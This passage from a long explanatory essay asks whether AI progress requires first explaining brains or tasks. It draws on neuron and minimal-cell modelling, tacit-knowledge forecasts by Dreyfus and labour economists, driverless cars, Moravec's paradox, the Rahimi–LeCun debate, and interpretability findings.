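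The crab's rhythm also survives large changes in temperature. When the water warms by 15 °C, the rhythm runs two to three times as fast, but the neurons keep firing in the same order. *Temperature compensation in a small rhythmic circuit* reproduced this in a simplified model. Building the model required setting 31 values for the strengths of currents and synapses, and another 24 for how those change with temperature. A random search would almost never find a combination that works, so the study used an optimisation program, which found many different working combinations. A more recent modelling study, *Rhythmic circuit function*, found that the rhythm tolerates changes in the synapses better than changes in the neurons' own electrical properties.

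Researchers can explain the rhythm in outline. A pacemaker group sets the beat, and inhibition between groups of neurons makes them fire in turn. Researchers cannot yet fully explain how an individual animal's mixture of currents and synapses produces the rhythm and keeps it stable.

Byrnes's single line of code would do only part of what the ganglion does. It would produce a beat, and a few more lines would add the order of firing and the effect of temperature. Hormones and other chemicals also change the real rhythm in many ways, and a crab needs those changes. An engineer who wants to drive a pump can leave them out and ignore the crab's currents altogether.

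Marder also warns that a model that slavishly copies the brain's structure will be "as difficult to understand as the brain itself" and will be wrong, because every added detail brings its own approximations. Emulators may not mind the difficulty, since they want to build a working brain rather than explain one. But the errors are a problem for them, and adding more detail will not necessarily make the model more accurate.

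### A living cell with 149 unexplained genes

Biologists at the J. Craig Venter Institute (JCVI) in the United States wanted to make a cell with only the genes it needs to live and grow. They started with *Mycoplasma mycoides*, a bacterium that infects goats and already has a small genome. In 2010 they assembled a synthetic copy of its genome, with 901 genes, and transplanted it into a cell of a related species. The resulting organism, which they called JCVI-syn1.0, lived and reproduced under the synthetic genome's control.

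The team next used existing knowledge of genes to design a smaller genome, but *Investigation of Genome Biology by Synthetic Genome Engineering* reports that the design did not produce a living cell. They then used trial and error, with a piece of DNA that inserts itself at random places in a genome and disables whatever gene it lands in. If the cell still grew well, it did not need that gene. After four rounds, the team had classed 240 genes as essential and 432 as dispensable. Losing any of the other 229 slowed growth to some degree.

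The team could not delete every gene on the dispensable list, because two genes may do the same job, so that a cell can lose either one but not both. They therefore reduced the genome one eighth at a time and combined the reduced pieces. The result, JCVI-syn3.0, had 473 genes, 438 of which code for proteins. It grew, but its population took about three hours to double, compared with one hour for the original bacterium.

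*Essential metabolism for a minimal cell* reports that when researchers published JCVI-syn3.0 in 2016, nobody could assign a specific function to 149 of its genes. For 84 of these, biologists knew something general, such as the type of reaction the protein speeds up. They had no idea what the other 65 or so did.

That number has fallen slowly. Mushegian, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal organism JCVI-syn3.0, an engineered derivative of Mycoplasma mycoides*, put the share of the cell's protein-coding genes with unknown functions at about 15 per cent. They compared the proteins these genes encode with databases of known ones, partly using AlphaFold's predicted shapes, and suggested likely functions for 16. That leaves 40 to 50 with no proposed function, depending on how one counts, and laboratory tests still have to confirm the 16. Some of the suggestions are puzzling. For example,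 one essential gene seems to encode a disabled bacterial toxin, and nobody knows why a cell would need it.

The team made a new genome but not a whole cell. The recipient cell supplied the membrane, the machinery for reading genes and everything else needed to start. The team still had to know how to write long stretches of DNA and move them between cells. It was easy to tell whether an attempt had worked, because a failed genome gave no growing cells. The team did not need to know what the 149 genes did, because the genes would still work in the cell.

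### A simulation of the same cell

The team later put 19 genes back to make JCVI-syn3A, a healthier version that grows faster. In March 2026 chemists at the University of Illinois and their collaborators published a computer model of its whole life cycle in *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D* (Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues, 2026). The model covers metabolism, DNA copying, protein production, growth and division, and tracks where the cell's components are as well as how many there are. Yates (2026), in *Team simulates a living cell that grows and divides*, reports that simulating one 105-minute cycle took six days of computing. One graphics processor handled DNA copying and another handled the rest. Over repeated runs, the simulated cycle length was on average within two minutes of the real one.

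That agreement is impressive, but it doesn't independently test everything in the model, because Thornburg and colleagues used images of real cells to constrain how the simulated cell grows. Yates also says that experiments repeatedly guided the work. The model averages the behaviour of molecules rather than tracking individual atoms. But it does reproduce several other measurements, including how long the cell's RNA messages last and its number of ribosomes, the machines that build proteins.

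To get this far, the modellers needed to understand far more than the people who built the cell, who could include genes without knowing what they did. The group spent years working out the cell's chemical reactions and their rates, in a series of papers that began in 2018. *Kinetic Modeling of the Genetic Information Processes in a Minimal Cell* still counted 91 genes of unclear function among JCVI-syn3A's 452 protein-coding genes. A modeller can include the resources needed to make such a gene's protein, but not what the protein does. Deleting one of these genes from the model would therefore only save the simulated cell some material, whereas the real cell might die without it.

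### Uploading a mind and building a capable machine

Some people hope to upload a mind by emulating a particular person's brain so well that the person's memories and character continue on a computer. This is much harder than emulating a typical brain. BAAIWorm's team could fill gaps with values from similar neurons because they wanted a typical worm, but a person's memories presumably lie in the details that differ between brains. Copying the brain physically, as the JCVI team copied a genome, would not be easier. Chemists can synthesize a genome from its sequence of letters, and a living cell can read it, but nobody knows of any comparable sequence that records what an adult has learned.

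Cheap computers are the closest to being ready of Hanson's three requirements for emulation. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, researchers have already run simulations approaching the size of a human brain, though with greatly simplified neurons. Scanning has far to go. The largest piece of human brain mapped in enough detail to see synapses is about a cubic millimetre, and the researchers had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm to about $100 for recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 each, mapping the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* projects a cost of about $1 per neuron by 2030, which would bring the total to $86 billion.

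Modeling each type of cell is the hardest part. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that recording every neuron in a living mammal's brain will remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future. Researchers would therefore have to infer each neuron's behavior from its structure and chemistry, which nobody can yet do reliably even for a worm. Brain emulation does need an explanation we lack, but it is an explanation of how neurons work rather than how a brain thinks.

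In the comments on his essay, Byrnes doubts that a scan of every neuron and synapse would be enough to make an uploaded person feel and act the same. He suspects that some circuits, especially in the brainstem, depend on finer details. He expects human-level AGI to come before uploading, since its builders can choose their own mechanism and need not preserve anyone's memories. People already hold conversations with language models, although nobody has emulated a worm. Because we can't yet explain the worm's neurons, we have a fairly good reason to expect that uploading a person is a long way off, but we can infer little from this about when engineers will build a machine that can do a person's work.

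## Skills people cannot put into words, and the forecast that machines would lack them

Much of people's work depends on skills they cannot describe. An experienced driver can turn across traffic without being able to say how large a gap is large enough. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell." He called such knowledge tacit. One of his examples was that a thorough course in the theory of the motor car cannot replace a driver's skill.

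Polanyi was writing about people, but others turned his remark into a forecast about machines. They reasoned that programming a computer requires stating the rules it will follow, so nobody can program a skill whose rules nobody can state. This applies the argument from missing explanation to one skill at a time. They named particular tasks, so we can check the forecast.

The forecast requires two assumptions beyond Polanyi's claim. A cyclist may be unable to say how to stay upright even though a physicist can work it out, so the forecaster must assume that nobody can find the rules, even by studying the skill from outside. The forecaster must also assume that a computer needs rules stated by a person.

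### Dreyfus and the programs of the 1960s

In 1964 the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, hired the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus to assess the AI research of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. According to Brey (2001), Dreyfus concluded that their programs solved some problems but gave no insight into intelligence. RAND published his report as *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965).

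Simon had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Dreyfus pointed out that the chess program Simon wrote with Newell and J. C. Shaw had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 1960. Five government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation in ten years, but Anthony Oettinger, who had built the first mechanical dictionary, called the outlook for good automatic translation "grim".

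Dreyfus thought these programs all failed because they applied explicit rules to separate, clearly defined facts, which people often don't do. A chess player notices an undefended rook without checking every piece in turn, because the rest of the board draws attention to it. Someone betting on a horse looks at its age, jockey and past results, but may also realise that a recent quarrel between the jockey and the owner matters. No programmer can list every such fact in advance, and a program that checked them all would never finish. Language raised a further problem because the meaning of each word depends on the words around it, so a program that had to work out the words one at a time could not work out any of them.

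Dreyfus sorted intelligent activities into four classes and listed the kind of program that suited each. For the class that included translating natural language and recognising varied or distorted patterns, he wrote "None". He said that progress on these "must await computers of an entirely different sort", and that the only existing prototype was the poorly understood human brain. He did not say that machines would never do them. In his 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do*, he extended his attack on the assumption that all knowledge can be written as explicit rules, and argued that human understanding also depends on having a body.

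AI researchers responded angrily. In his reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus: A Budget of Fallacies* (1968), Seymour Papert of MIT mocked Dreyfus's claim that a computer could not move a mechanical arm fast enough to play ping-pong. Papert was right about the arm. In 2024 a Google DeepMind robot won 13 of 29 table-tennis matches against human players, though it lost every match against the most advanced players.

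Dreyfus was right about his main target, however. Programmers kept writing rules for decades but never produced a program that could translate general text well or reliably recognise ordinary objects. But in chess, Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 by examining 200 million positions a second, which made up for its lack of a human player's sense of which moves to consider.

He was wrong about what would have to replace the rules. The systems that now translate text and recognise objects still run on digital computers, which he thought unsuitable, but they use a different kind of program. A modern language model avoids the circle he described by interpreting words together instead of settling one before the next. It represents each word as a long list of numbers, which can place the word partway between two meanings, and each layer of the model adjusts all the lists based on one another.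 Training set how these adjustments are made, without anyone working out rules for them.

Dreyfus included the relevant clue in his own table, that people learn such skills from examples and not from rules. He even discussed an early program by Leonard Uhr and Charles Vossler that devised its own tests for telling patterns apart. He was right that it lacked human flexibility, but that did not show what a much larger program could learn.

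### Routine tasks and the left turn

Economists made a similar forecast when they tried to explain why the spread of computers had raised demand for educated workers. Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, called a task routine if a machine could do it by following explicit programmed rules. They called a task nonroutine if people did not understand its rules well enough to write them in code, and quoted Polanyi to explain why so many tasks were nonroutine. They expected computers to replace people at routine tasks, such as bookkeeping, and to make people more productive at nonroutine ones, such as managing.

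This account fitted the computers of the time well. Using American data from 1960 to 1998, Autor and colleagues found that work had shifted away from routine tasks since the 1970s, and that the shift was concentrated in the industries that computerised fastest. Their model could explain about 60 per cent of the estimated shift in demand towards college-educated workers between 1970 and 1998.

Their examples of nonroutine tasks included driving through city traffic and reading the scrawled handwriting on a personal cheque. They said only that nobody could "at present" describe these skills as programmable rules, and they mentioned in a footnote that neural networks were under development. But Yann LeCun and colleagues had already reported in 1998 that a commercial system using neural networks was reading several million cheques a day.

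In their 2004 book, *The New Division of Labor*, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane described the driver of a bakery truck turning left across oncoming traffic. So many factors were involved, they wrote, that "it is hard to imagine discovering the set of rules" behind the driver's behaviour. Others were less cautious. The university's own report on the book was headlined *Computers won't replace human capacity for problem-solving in workplace, authors write*.

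Levy and Murnane (2005), in *How Computerized Work and Globalization Shape Human Skill Demands*, argued that a computer can replace a person at a task if someone can put the information into a form it can use and express the processing as rules. These rules can be deductive or inductive. A programmer works out a deductive rule from the logic of the task, such as an airport kiosk's rule for checking whether a credit card matches a reservation. A statistical program estimates an inductive rule from past cases. Their example was software that used fourteen items from the mortgage application to predict whether a borrower would default. Its makers had fitted an equation to the records of earlier loans, without asking loan officers how they judged applicants.

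Levy and Murnane counted neural networks as a source of inductive rules, but they put the left turn in a third group of tasks, whose rules nobody could articulate "at least today". This was a mistake, because training can find an inductive rule without anyone having to articulate it. Whether training can find one for left turns depends on having enough suitable examples, a large enough model and enough compute. We can learn little about any of these from a driver's inability to explain the turn.

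### Cars without drivers

The first public test, held the same year Levy and Murnane's book came out, seemed to support them. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, offered $1 million for a vehicle that could drive itself across the Mojave Desert. Fifteen finalists set out on 13 March 2004, but none finished, and the best covered about seven miles.

When DARPA repeated the race on 8 October 2005, five vehicles completed the 132-mile course. Stanford's vehicle won in 6 hours and 53 minutes, an average of 19 miles an hour. Scientific American's *Robot Race Backgrounder* counts four successes because the fifth vehicle exceeded the time limit. It also reports that some veteran roboticists had expected the challenge to go unmet for years. But the desert had no oncoming traffic, so the race did not test the left turn. Another contest in 2007, which Carnegie Mellon University won, put the robots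 in a mock town among other moving vehicles.

Google revealed in October 2010 that it had been testing self-driving cars on public roads in California. The cars had driven down Lombard Street, a steep and winding street in San Francisco (Los Angeles Times, *Google is testing self-driving cars*, 2010). Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute (2010) reported that they had covered more than 140,000 miles with slight human help and more than 1,000 with none. By August 2012 the total had passed 300,000 miles, according to Google's *The self-driving car logs more miles on new wheels* (2012). By October 2016 it had reached 2 million (Korosec, *Google's Self-Driving Cars Have More Driving Experience Than Any Human*, 2016).

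These were still test cars with people on board to take over. Waymo, the company that grew out of the project, opened a driverless service to the general public in Phoenix in October 2020 and later expanded to other cities. In 2025, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo published a comparison with human drivers, covering 56.7 million driverless miles up to January of that year. They found about 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had in the same areas, and 96 per cent fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, where drivers turn left across traffic. Waymo did the analysis itself and chose where its cars would operate, but that doesn't easily explain such large differences.

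Popular Science's *Left turns are hard for self-driving cars and people alike* calls an unprotected left turn, made with no green arrow to hold back oncoming cars, "one of the hardest maneuvers for any driver". Waymo's software handles such turns partly with networks that have learned from recorded traffic to predict what other road users will do, so no one first had to discover the rules the bakery driver follows.

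If Levy and Murnane meant that automation would take a long time, they were partly right. Six years passed between their book and Google's announcement, and sixteen before the public could hail a driverless car. But engineers spent those years gathering data, improving sensors and dealing with rare situations, rather than waiting for psychologists to explain how people drive.

### Polanyi's paradox and two ways around it

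David Autor returned to the question in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014). He used "Polanyi's paradox" to mean the obstacle that tacit knowledge creates for programmers. He argued that engineers cannot program a computer to simulate a process that neither they nor other scientists explicitly understand. This claim is close to the hidden premise of the argument from missing explanation. He then described two ways engineers get around the obstacle.

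One way to automate such a task is to simplify its surroundings until it no longer needs the tacit skill. Autor gives the example of warehouses that used robots from Kiva Systems, a company Amazon bought in 2012. The robots carried whole shelves across a flat floor to human workers, who did the picking and packing. He thought Google's car depended on the same approach, and called the car "more akin to a train running on invisible tracks". It compared what its sensors detected with maps that people had prepared by hand, and it signaled its human operator to take over if it met an unexpected detour or a police officer directing traffic.

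Maps made the task easier, and Waymo still uses them. But a map shows only what stays in place, so it does not solve the problem Levy and Murnane had chosen, which requires judging whether an approaching driver will slow down. Waymo's cars also still depend on people in unusual situations. When a power cut put out traffic lights in San Francisco in December 2025, many of the cars stopped in the road, and the company said a surge of requests to its remote staff had contributed to the delays.

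The other way is machine learning. Autor's example is recognising a chair. A programmer might specify legs, a seat and a back, but some chairs have no legs or no back, and a looser definition would also include tables. A learning program instead receives many pictures that people have labelled and estimates which features make the label "chair" likely. People can label the pictures without being able to explain how they recognise a chair.

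Autor was cautious about how far this would go. He found the tools of 2014 uncannily accurate at times but usually "only so-so", and noted that one of the pictures a Google network had identified as cats appeared to show coffee cups. He doubted that a program could infer from any number of pictures that a chair is made for sitting on. He reported that some researchers expected more data and computing power to bring machines up to human level, while others expected machines to keep missing the most important exceptions.

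Events have favoured the first group, at least for recognition and translation. In 2016 Google switched its translation service to neural networks, which learned from texts that people had already translated. Those translators could choose the right word but could not have written down a complete set of rules for doing so. Given a photograph of an unfamiliar object, current models can also discuss whether someone could sit on it. They learned what things are for largely from text, which the chair example left out.

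The economist Daniel Susskind disputes Autor's claim that machine learning works by inferring the rules that people tacitly apply. In *Re-Thinking the Capabilities of Machines in Economics* (2017), he argues that the machine's rules need not resemble a person's. One of his examples is a system that identified skin cancer from photographs as accurately as dermatologists after training on 129,450 images. He describes the system as searching through past cases, but a trained network does not look up its examples. His main point still holds. The builders needed a way to tell right answers from wrong ones, but the network did not have to reach the right answers the way a doctor does.

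Susskind also lists tasks that economists had called hard to automate shortly before someone automated them, but two of his examples are weak. He counts the 2005 desert race for driverless cars against a claim about city traffic, and restaurant tablets against a claim about waiters, though the tablets have customers enter their own orders. Identifying a bird is a better example. Autor had named it as a tacit skill, and by 2015 an app could do it from a photograph.

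Susskind also suggests that tacit skills may now be easier to automate than other skills. He quotes a rule of thumb from the AI researcher Andrew Ng, that AI can probably automate any mental task needing "less than one second of thought". This was often true because people who can make a judgement in a second can label a million examples cheaply, even if they cannot explain their judgements.

Autor's more recent work puts less weight on which tasks machines can do. The subtitle of his 2022 paper *The Labor Market Impacts of Technological Change* describes a shift in economists' thinking from "Unbridled Enthusiasm" to "Vast Uncertainty". In Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Real Impact of Automation on Jobs* (2025), he argues that the effect on workers depends on whether the machine takes over the expert part of a job or the rest, not just on how many tasks are exposed to automation.

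### Why hands and eyes lag behind

Machines are still much worse than people at many tasks that involve handling objects. In 2014 Autor wrote that no affordable robot could do the work of warehouse pickers, who find, grasp and box thousands of different products. In May 2025 Amazon announced that Vulcan, a robot with a sense of touch, could handle about three quarters of the types of item in its warehouses. That is a large advance, but Vulcan works at a fixed station with shelves designed for it. Nobody yet sells a machine that can tidy an ordinary kitchen as well as a person.

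Visual perception is a less obvious weakness. Models that do well on hard written questions can still fail at visual tasks most people find easy, such as reading a clock face or following crossing lines in a drawing. Extra reasoning probably helps less with these mistakes than with written problems, because a model cannot easily infer a detail it failed to see.

People cannot state the rules for translating a poem, recognising a friend or folding a shirt, yet machines do the first two far better than the third. Polanyi's paradox does not explain this difference, because all three skills are tacit.

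The roboticist Hans Moravec proposed another explanation in the 1980s. He observed that it was comparatively easy to give computers adult performance in intelligence tests or draughts, and "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement. He attributed this pattern, now called Moravec's paradox, to evolution, which has had hundreds of millions of years to refine seeing and moving but very little time to refine abstract reasoning. A skill that feels effortless may therefore depend on a great deal of complex processing that we don't notice. Autor preferred Polanyi's version, because people invented logic and arithmetic and so can state their rules, but never had to work out the rules of walking. That explanation fitted the machines of 2014, but it fits language models badly, because they write fluent prose even though nobody can state the rules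 for doing so.

Moravec's account fits the evidence better here. Language evolved much later than grasping, so on his account it should be easier to reproduce, and it was. But vision is also very old, and networks became good at naming the objects in photographs before they could hold a conversation, which is the reverse of the order his account implies.

A shortage of data explains both facts. People had put billions of labelled or captioned photographs and a vast amount of text on the internet before anyone trained a large network on them. They had recorded almost nothing about what fingers feel, or how hard fingers press, while folding a shirt. Driving is in between, because a company can record it by sending out cars, and the software only has to steer, accelerate and brake, whereas software that moves a hand has to control more than twenty joints. Shortage of data may also explain some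 of the errors in perception. People who write captions usually name what is in a picture but seldom count the fence posts or note which of two lines is longer, so captions give a network few examples of such details to learn from.

Translation is a cleaner comparison, because the skill is equally hard to explain whatever the language, while the amount of available text varies enormously. Machines translate well between English and French, and much less well between languages with little published text. If people's inability to explain the skill were the obstacle, the two cases should be about equally hard.

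Moravec's explanation and the data explanation are compatible. A one-year-old learns to grasp from far less experience than any robot has needed, probably because evolution has already supplied much of the skill. Engineers who cannot copy what evolution built need more examples instead, and examples of movement are hard to collect. A robot must practise in real time, with objects that break, or in a simulation that models friction and soft materials imperfectly. Robotics companies therefore now pay people to guide robot arms through household tasks while computers record every movement. This method does not require these people to explain how they fold a shirt, which they cannot do.

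## The forecast that AI must wait for a science of the mind

Dreyfus and the economists made forecasts about particular skills. Between 2007 and 2012, several writers made a similar forecast about intelligence as a whole. They thought engineers would have to wait until someone explained how minds work, but they disagreed about where the explanation would come from. Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves looked to brain science, the physicist David Deutsch to philosophy, and Eliezer Yudkowsky to AI researchers willing to work out what intelligence is. None of them thought machine intelligence was impossible, and Yudkowsky expected it to become dangerously powerful.

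### The complexity brake

Allen and Greaves published *The Singularity Isn't Near* in *MIT Technology Review* in October 2011. They were responding to Ray Kurzweil, who expected machines to surpass human intelligence by about 2045, an event he called the singularity. They argued that this would require smarter software as well as faster computers. The blog post *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) quotes their claim that such software "requires a prior scientific understanding of the foundations of human cognition". *Existential risk from AI* quotes a blunter version, that without a deep understanding of cognition, "we can't create the software that could spark the singularity".

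AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* sets out Allen and Greaves's argument. Human-level software could come from a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, from duplicating a brain, or from creating something equivalent from scratch, but they thought all three would take too long. In their view, scientists had barely begun to understand cognition, a brain scan would not show a modeller how the scanned parts behave, and AI research did not seem to be speeding up.

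Allen and Greaves called the common obstacle the "complexity brake". As scientists look more closely at a natural system, they usually need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories to describe it, so progress gets harder. They considered the brain an extreme case because evolution and experience had refined each of its circuits individually. The economist Arnold Kling, in *The Complexity Brake*, saw the same pattern in cancer research and macroeconomics.

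Allen and Greaves also compared the brain to a bird, in a passage quoted in Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*. They argued that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy would not be enough to simulate its flight, because the diagram would not show how the parts work together. The worm simulations support this. But the Wrights were trying to fly, not to simulate a bird, and the comparison gives no reason why a machine built from scratch must wait for brain science.

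Their evidence about machines built from scratch was mostly that existing programs were narrow. A program that played excellent chess could not use its skill in other games, they wrote, and the best medical programs could not deduce that a tightrope walker must have a good sense of balance. This was true in 2011, but knowing how far AI had to go did not show how fast it would progress. AI Impacts judged that the essay gave too little evidence to settle the matter.

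Kurzweil replied in the same magazine to Allen and Greaves, who had objected that his trends in computing were not physical laws. He answered that technology as a whole can be predictable in the same way as a gas, even though nobody can predict the path of one gas molecule. He also repeated his argument from the small size of the genome. He said he hoped to borrow methods from the brain, not to simulate a whole brain without understanding what its parts do, and he remarked that much of AI had "progressed without significant insight as to how the brain performs similar functions".

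That remark was the best answer to Allen and Greaves, though Kurzweil gave it little emphasis. Lincoln Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, rejected their premise outright, mainly because he thought engineers could scan and simulate systems they did not understand. He was right that engineers could build AI without that understanding, but scanning and simulation is the one approach that requires a good deal of it.

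### Deutsch and the theory of creativity

David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, was surer than Allen both that AGI is possible and that researchers were nowhere near it. In a 2012 essay for the magazine *Aeon*, published in shorter form by the Oxford Martin School (2012), he argued from the universality of computation, the principle that a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can emulate anything the laws of physics require a physical object to do, in as much detail as anyone likes. A brain is a physical object, so some program must be able to do whatever a brain does.

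Knowing that a program exists does not help anyone find it. Deutsch wrote that the field of AGI had made "no progress whatever" in six decades, and that nobody in 2012 was better at programming an AGI than Turing would have been. In his view, the ability to create new explanations sets people apart. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he held that people do this by guessing and criticising their guesses, and that experience can test ideas but never supply them. He therefore compared trying to build an AGI that turns experiences, rewards and punishments into ideas to trying to cure infections by balancing the bodily humours.

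Deutsch called the whole problem "a matter of philosophy, not computer science or neurophysiology". In the full essay he compared building an AGI without understanding how it works to "expecting skyscrapers to learn to fly if we build them tall enough". His premise differs from Allen's. He thought engineers had to explain the function, which is Marr's top level, rather than the brain, and that a complete account of the nerve cells would not give them that explanation.

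Deutsch also thought the missing idea might be short. Humans can create explanations and apes cannot, so the information needed to do it must lie in the fairly small differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. But evolution produced those differences without any philosophy, by varying genomes and keeping what worked. If a blind search found the program once, nobody strictly needs a theory of creativity to find it again, and Deutsch has to show that engineers could not run a search that is good enough. A post on the forum LessWrong, *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, already disputed the account of the field he gave in *Aeon*. It agreed with him about universality but objected that Bayesian networks and some kinds of neural network had been an important advance.

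### Yudkowsky's two claims

In *Artificial Addition* (2007), Yudkowsky imagined a world in which people can add numbers but don't know how they do it, because they evolved the ability instead of learning it. Their calculators look up sums in a huge table that experts have typed in by hand, and fail at any sum outside the table. To fix this, some experts want to enter more facts or buy faster computers, while others hope to scan a brain or to train a neural network that will add without its makers ever understanding how. Nobody asks what addition is, although anyone who knew could write a short program for it. The story satirizes AI research, and its moral is that people who lack a basic insight should look for it instead of trying to succeed without it.

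*Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* (2008) recounts a conversation with a man who admired neural networks because they solved problems without anyone knowing how. Yudkowsky told him that not knowing how your AI works "is not good. It is bad." He then gave two reasons that are easy to confuse.

Yudkowsky's first reason was about capability. He said it is hard to build a flying machine if all you know about flight is that birds somehow do it, and that you need a concept of lift. The Wrights are a poor example for him, since they worked from measurements and had no accepted theory of lift. His second reason was about danger. He said that even if someone did build an AI without understanding it, they could not predict that anything good would come of it. This second claim does not depend on the first, and it matters only if the first is false.

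As neural networks improved, critics cited the essays as a failed forecast. Defenders replied that Yudkowsky had been warning about safety and mocking people who treated ignorance as a method, and that he had never said it was impossible to build AI without understanding it. In a book chapter published the same year as the second essay, he wrote that faster hardware steadily "lowers the barrier that keeps us from building AI without a deep understanding", so he did not believe the hidden premise as a general law. But in the parable he ridiculed the plan of training a network nobody understands, and that plan worked better than he expected. In March 2023 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model, was "a bit smarter than I thought this technology was going to scale to".

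### How networks learned to add

A language model's training begins with a score for how badly it predicts text. For a text of *N* pieces, each a word or part of a word, the score is

loss = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ₙ

where *p*ₙ is the probability the model gave to the piece that actually came *n*th, after it had processed all the earlier ones. If the model gave that piece a probability of 1, it adds nothing to the sum. If the model gave it one chance in a thousand, it adds about 6.9. Training adjusts the parameters to lower this loss.

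Suppose the training text contains "47 + 38 =". A model can lower its loss by storing the answer, but it can't store every possible sum. Parameters that carry out a general method of addition also lower the loss on new sums, so training tends to move towards them if the network is large enough and has enough examples. No programmer writes or requests the method. The same is true of grammar, the rules of chess and anything else that helps predict what people write.

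Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) analysed the inner workings of a small network that had learned to add numbers as if on a clock face with 113 hours, so that 100 plus 20 makes 7. For a long time during training, the network could solve only the sums it had practised, but much later it began to solve the others too. The researchers found that it represented each number as a set of angles and combined them using the school formulas for the sine and cosine of a sum. Nobody had designed this method, and discovering it took careful work.

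This is close to the plan that Yudkowsky satirised. Unlike the experts in his parable, Nanda's team knew what addition is. But those experts could add, so they could have supplied as many correct examples as a network needed.

Developers now also train models on problems whose answers a computer can check. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described a model that it had trained this way on mathematics and programming. The company rewarded the model for correct final answers and a required layout, and showed it no worked solutions at that stage. The model's score on a difficult American school competition rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent. Its solutions also grew longer, and it began to recheck its own steps. The model had earlier learned from text in which people correct themselves, but nobody had programmed it to recheck its work on these problems.

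### Alchemy and the steam engine

Accepting a prize at the field's largest conference in December 2017, the AI researcher Ali Rahimi said that machine learning had become "alchemy". Alchemists had developed useful metals, dyes and glass, he said, but they had also believed in leeches and in turning lead into gold. He thought alchemy was good enough for a photo-sharing service but not for systems used in health care or public debate. He described an engineer whose network's error rate rose from under 25 per cent to nearly 100 because another team had changed how the software rounded numbers.

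Another of Rahimi's examples was batch normalisation, a step that rescales the numbers passing between a network's layers so that their average and spread stay steady. Almost everyone used it because it made training faster. Its inventors said it worked by reducing shifts in those numbers during training, and Rahimi rightly complained that people repeated this without evidence. In 2018 Shibani Santurkar and colleagues deliberately added such shifts after the rescaling step, and the networks trained almost as well. So for three years engineers had relied on a technique that worked while believing an explanation that was probably wrong.

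Theory had larger gaps as well. Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues had recently trained networks on photographs with random labels, so that a picture of a dog might be marked "lorry", and the networks memorised every label. According to the usual theory, a model does well on new examples because it is too simple to memorise the old ones. This could not explain why the same networks, when trained on the correct labels, did well on new photographs.

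Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, called Rahimi's charge insulting and wrong. He wrote that the artefact has almost always come before the theory in the history of technology, as the steam engine came before thermodynamics, the aeroplane before aerodynamics, and radio before information theory. He thought the demand for theory was dangerous because the same attitude had led researchers to abandon neural networks for more than ten years, despite good evidence that they worked.

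The steam engine is a fair example of a machine that was built before its theory, if the theory is thermodynamics. Thomas Newcomen built his engine in 1712, and James Watt patented his improved version in 1769. Sadi Carnot published the first theory of how much work an engine can get from heat in 1824, but few engineers read it, and physicists did not put the subject on a firm basis until about 1850. By then the best pumping engines in Cornwall did more than ten times as much work per bushel of coal as Newcomen's.

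But Newcomen's engine also depended on the earlier discovery of air pressure. Steam filled a cylinder, cold water condensed the steam, and air pressure drove the piston into the resulting vacuum. Evangelista Torricelli had measured that pressure in the 1640s, and Denis Papin had published a small piston engine based on it in 1690. It isn't clear how much of this work Newcomen, an ironmonger, had read. Radio is an even weaker example. It came before information theory, but Heinrich Hertz produced radio waves in the 1880s while testing James Clerk Maxwell's theory, which had predicted them. For almost any machine, one can find a theory that came earlier and another that came later, so LeCun's list shows that builders rarely have all the theory, but it doesn't show that theory is unnecessary.

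Researchers in 2017 had the calculus used in training, a good deal of statistics and reliable ways to measure a network's errors, but they could not explain why large networks work as well as they do. Rahimi wanted simple experiments that would begin to explain this, and LeCun's examples don't count against that. The two men disagreed about whether the field should hold back in the meantime. The field did not hold back, and over the next nine years networks became far larger and more capable.

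### What developers can explain

The developers of a language model know its design, how they trained it and the value of every parameter. They can list each multiplication that led to an answer, but they usually cannot explain in terms a person could use why the model gave that answer rather than another. They also lack a theory of the brain and a full theory of the task.

In March 2025, Anthropic researchers showed how one of the company's Claude models added 36 and 59. One set of internal steps estimated the size of the answer, another worked out that it had to end in 5, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools, adding the 6 and the 9 and carrying the 1. It had learned to add from examples and had separately learned how people explain addition, so Polanyi's remark that we know more than we can tell also applies to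 the model.

The researchers said their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases it captured only part of what the model did, and a person needed hours to understand how the model handled a prompt a few dozen words long. In the same month, a Google DeepMind team reported that a leading technique of this kind was worse than a much simpler one at detecting harmful requests, and the team cut back its work on the technique.

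Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in April 2025 that this lack of understanding was "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". BASF's catalyst is a partial precedent, since nobody could explain it for almost seventy years. But the catalyst did only one thing, and chemists could measure how well it worked, whereas a language model does thousands of things, some of which its developers discover only after they release it.

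### From sums to the Riemann hypothesis

Daniel Litt (2026) notes in *A beginning for mathematics* that three years earlier AI systems "could not reliably add two numbers". By September 2026, when he wrote this, they were resolving major open questions in mathematics on their own.

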